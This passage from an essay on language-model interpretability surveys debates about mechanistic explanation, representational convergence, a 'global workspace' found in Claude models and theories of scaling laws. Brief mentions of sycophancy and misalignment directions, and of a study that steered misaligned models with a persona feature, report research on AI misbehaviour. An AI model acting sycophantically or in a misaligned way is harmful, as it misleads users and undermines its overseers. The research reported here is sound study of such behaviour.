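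The evidence so far points against an informative unified explanation of a whole language model. The neurons that matter for arithmetic in Llama3-8B are in its MLPs, while learning from examples depends on certain attention heads, and a model can have both a memorised answer and a method for calculating it. Every answer does come from attention heads and MLPs that multiply and add numbers, but this explanation is trivial because it is equally true of a useless model.

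### Whether a network can be taken apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should not expect to reduce systems as complex as language models to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

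Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could grasp would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short description captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A compressed description also tends to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the cases where a system is dangerous.

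The equations of fluid flow describe a large system in a few lines because most molecular details do not affect the flow. We cannot assume that most of a language model's details are similarly irrelevant, because training adjusts its weights in ways that improve its predictions. This is a strong argument against explaining everything a model does in one paragraph, but a much weaker one against explaining one behaviour, or against a library of explanations that no one person has read in full.

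Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Their essay concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". After the essay appeared, the OpenAI study produced at least one return by using a persona feature to make misaligned models behave better.

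The essay instead recommends *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and alters them to change behaviour. The directions for sycophancy and misalignment are patterns of this kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues would see no conflict between studying such patterns and looking for mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), they point out that biologists describe mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the only mechanistic one, so they reject the charge that the search for mechanisms is reductionist.

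Williams and colleagues also reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how researchers set it up. A small one might find a single feature for sport where a larger one finds separate features for football and tennis. Williams and colleagues suggest that both divisions may be acceptable, and that researchers should judge them by how well they support understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose. Researchers often instead treat the difference as a sign that they have not yet found the real features.

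Accepting several decompositions does not make all of them equally good. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes an unusually demanding test of one. After researchers have worked out which parts of a system do what, they put the account back together as a working model, a step called *recomposition*. Researchers at OpenAI tried this with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images:

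1. They sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families, according to what they respond to.
2. They traced the connections between families. Detectors for simple stripes feed detectors for lines, which feed detectors for curves.
3. They took a blank network and set its weights by hand to follow this description.
4. They showed both networks the same artificial images. The curve detectors they had built by hand responded much like the ones that training had produced.

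Rabiza takes the result as evidence that networks can be explained like other mechanisms, and counts such an explanation as a mechanism sketch because it deliberately leaves out the hardware. The experiment is good evidence about curve detection in one network, but it doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a whole language model this way. Rabiza acknowledges that knowing a model's components may not reveal the high-level rules that govern the whole system.

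Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that handles new cases well must have learned some of the structure in its training data. They consider its internal computation an implicit explanation of its answers, which researchers should try to extract. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if each of its steps matches the network's activity at the corresponding layer. By this standard, the pizza algorithm would be a poor explanation of a network that used the clock algorithm, even if both always gave the same sums.

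This view does not imply that a single explanation covers a whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a set of inputs, so the explanation for sums could differ completely from the explanation for poems. They also accept that some of what researchers extract may be a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour instead. Their example, from neuroscience, is weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. Watching the fish catch prey showed them that they were dealing with two phenomena, because whole-body signals come mainly from other fish, while prey disturb only a small part of the field. They then applied small, local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

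For a language model, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. Suppose a probe finds that a model represents a statement as true. The model might have something like a belief, which should change with the evidence but not with what is at stake. Or it might only be treating the statement as true for the current task. The probe alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but varying the evidence and the stakes across conversations might. Friedman and Duede's advice is about how to choose what a mechanism should explain. They don't reject mechanistic research, and their fish example ends with the discovery of a mechanism.

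### Whether different models represent things alike

Even if nobody can describe a whole model, many models might work alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable. They had found that better models represent the same items more similarly, even when the models differ in design or one processes images and another text.

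Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because the neurons don't correspond. They compare the relations between items instead. One measure, *neighbour overlap*, asks whether the items closest to "cat" in one network are also closest to it in the other. Other measures, such as *centred kernel alignment*, compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. The two can disagree. Here are four animals in two imaginary networks that represent each one by a single number:

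| Network | Cat | Lynx | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Every animal has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is perfect. But in A the cat and the lynx are closer together than the two fish, while in B they are four times as far apart as the fish.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that such scores can rise merely because the networks are larger. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600, so the larger networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's "cat" might be paired with the other's "trout", and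 used the similarity that remained as a baseline for judging the real score.

After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap remained, even between networks that process different kinds of data, but the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis that networks converge on which things are close to each other.

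The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global similarity may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match among many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. In their account, the measures differ in how strictly they define agreement. Under the Platonic hypothesis, models agree by the strictest standard, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is close to the loosest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so contrasting "local" with "global" is too simple.

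It is also unclear what the networks would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) doubts that similarity is enough to show that networks represent the same thing, citing the *disjunction problem*, an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If an animal is in the same internal state when it sees a cat and when it sees a small dog in poor light, similarity alone can't settle whether the state represents cats and is sometimes wrong, or represents "cat or small dog in poor light" and is always right. The paper suggests looking at what a representation does for the system during a task.

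This evidence would be more useful for judging whether one explanation covers different models, because two language models could represent exactly the same words as neighbours and still use that information differently, as the clock and pizza algorithms do with numbers on a circle.

### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a structure common to many behaviours of Anthropic's Claude models. The idea came from the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately and without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from.

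To look for something similar in a language model, the researchers developed a method called the *Jacobian lens*:

1. At a given layer, calculate how a tiny change in the model's internal activity would alter its outputs at the current position and all later ones.
2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This removes effects that depend on one particular context.
3. From the average, derive a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activity along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "rugby" at some point.
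4. To read the model's state, list the words whose directions match its activity best.

Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the set of states that a few such directions can make up. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They repeated this with other categories, such as countries and animals. They also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. The table shows how often each swap put the new word in the model's top five answers, with all changes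 scaled to the same size.

| What the researchers exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of each concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

This result alone is not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says. The same directions' effect on reasoning is more informative. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered "franc" instead of "peseta", and its word for "hello" became "bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

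One change therefore affected several different tasks, which is the best evidence so far that different behaviours in a model use the same part. In the same experiment, however, the model did not need the J-space to continue a text in the right language, which is one of the most basic things a language model does. With the main contents of the J-space removed, the model kept most of its basic abilities but did badly at tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

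A shared workspace is also compatible with many types of mechanism. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. This indicates that the model squared 3 before subtracting 2, but not how it subtracts. It could do so by rotating a helix, combining many rules or recalling a stored answer. The workspace resembles a final common pathway in a disease, except that it comes in the middle, between the various processes that write to it and those that read from it.

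Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on two related models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the same collection of commentaries that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory but is less sure of the details, which may differ between models.

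Nanda also suggests why training would produce a workspace. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it has computed which ones it will use. Many later circuits may need "basketball", and many other names lead to it, so it helps if every circuit uses the same direction for it. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit uses doesn't need a common format. If Nanda is right, training explains both why a workspace develops and why much of the model's processing bypasses it.

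Whether the J-space is a "global workspace" depends on how closely it must resemble the brain's. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, find many parallels in what the two do. They also note that the brain keeps information in its workspace by looping signals, and such loops are largely absent within a single pass through a language model. In the brain, information also enters the workspace abruptly or not at all. Later tests found something like this in the model, but Dehaene and Naccache do not regard it as fully demonstrated. The brain and the model may therefore organise information in a similar way through different mechanisms.

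### Why larger models improve so regularly

The clearest regularity that a theory of training might explain is the *neural scaling law*. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

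*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In their fit, *E* is 1.69, *A* is 406.4, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. Limited size adds 0.35 to the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.16 to the loss of a model with 10 billion.

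The two terms that shrink are power laws, and as with other power laws, more than one process could produce them. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometrical explanation in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020):

1. Although thousands of numbers describe each input, the inputs lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, *d*.
2. A network with *N* parameters divides this surface into roughly *N* regions. The width of each region is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*).
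3. Within a region, the network approximates the right answer with a straight line or flat plane. The error of such an approximation grows with the square of the width, so it is proportional to *N*^(−2/*d*).
4. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error. It is therefore proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*), which makes α equal to 4/*d*.

An α of 0.34 would mean that text has about 12 dimensions in the relevant sense. Progress requires such large increases in model size because halving the width of the regions in 12 dimensions takes 2^12, or 4,096, times as many parameters.

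Eric Michaud and colleagues offered a different explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, or *quanta*, such as a fact or a small skill:

1. Some quanta are needed far more often than others. The *k*th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1 + α)).
2. A model learns the most common ones first, and the number it can hold, *n*, is proportional to *N*.
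3. The loss that remains comes from the quanta it has not learned. Adding up their frequencies gives a total proportional to *n*^(−α), and therefore to *N*^(−α).

If α were 1, for example, the frequencies would be proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The terms after the hundredth add up to about 1/100, and those after the two-hundredth to about 1/200, so a model twice as large would have half the avoidable loss.

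The two explanations make different predictions about data. In the geometrical account, adding training examples places them closer together on the surface, just as adding parameters makes the regions smaller, so β should be about the same as α. In the quantum account, a quantum has to occur a certain number of times in the training data for a model to learn it. The number of quanta that occur often enough in *D* tokens is proportional to *D*^(1/(1 + α)), which makes β equal to α/(1 + α). With α at 0.34, the geometrical account predicts a β of about 0.34 and the quantum account predicts about 0.25.

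Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.28 is closer to the second prediction. But when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in 2024, they got 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β, which favours the first. The estimates vary too much with the fitting method to show which prediction is right.

Changing the data would be a better test. Researchers could construct artificial tasks in which they vary the number of dimensions while keeping the frequencies of the skills fixed, and then do the reverse. It would support Sharma and Kaplan if the exponent changed with the dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues if it changed with the frequencies. Even if each theory worked on data designed to suit it, researchers would still have to find out which kind of data real text resembles.

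The loss on individual predictions could also provide evidence. If a model either has or lacks each quantum, the loss on some predictions should drop suddenly as models grow, even though the average loss falls smoothly. A gradual drop would be harder to interpret, because a prediction might depend on several quanta.

Another weakness of the quantum account is that it derives one power law from another, without explaining why how often skills are needed follows a power law in the first place. If it is correct, a single account of training would explain why the loss falls as it does, but would also imply that a model consists of a great many separately learned pieces, which need not work alike.

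### How far a general theory could reach

Neither derivation involves attention heads or circuits, so a general theory of deep learning that predicted loss perfectly might explain nothing about how a model adds or why it flatters users. Shi and colleagues suggest one way to connect such a theory to what happens inside networks. They trained theoretical models thousands of times and concluded that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity recur between independent runs. If this holds for large language models, a theory of training could predict which features of a representation are likely to recur in a new model.

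A unified theory of language models might not explain individual mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks could add in different ways, depending on the strength of attention, so a theory would need such details to predict the algorithm. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity does not count against a unified theory, because they recommend looking for general rules at whatever level the rules hold, as researchers on scaling laws do.

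Whether these rules count as an explanation of the model depends partly on how "explanation" is defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that trace real causes step by step through a network and that evidence could refute. They classify explanations that appeal to general laws separately. By their definition, a scaling law cannot explain an answer mechanistically, however accurate it is. Someone with a wider notion of explanation could accept the same evidence and disagree. People could also agree on the evidence but disagree about whether representation engineering is an alternative to mechanistic work or a form of it. The same is true of much of the dispute about the right way to divide a network.

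Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. For each behaviour, they could write descriptions of different lengths and test how well each predicts the model's answers, including in rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument implies that short descriptions will predict badly in rare cases.

Another factual question is whether people can understand the concepts that models use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if it matters to a model's computation but people could never grasp it, even with good explanations and tools. The weak form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour. They don't argue for the principle, but present it as a conjecture that their field depends on. If a network had a single mechanism throughout but that mechanism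 depended on alien concepts, the network would still have no explanation that people could use.

A complete explanation of a network would also not fully explain the many AI systems that let a model search the web, run programs or exchange messages with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a group of models, like a marketplace, may behave in ways that an account of each member does not explain. To explain why such a group settled on a plan, researchers would need to know which messages the models exchanged and in what order, and the weights do not contain that information.
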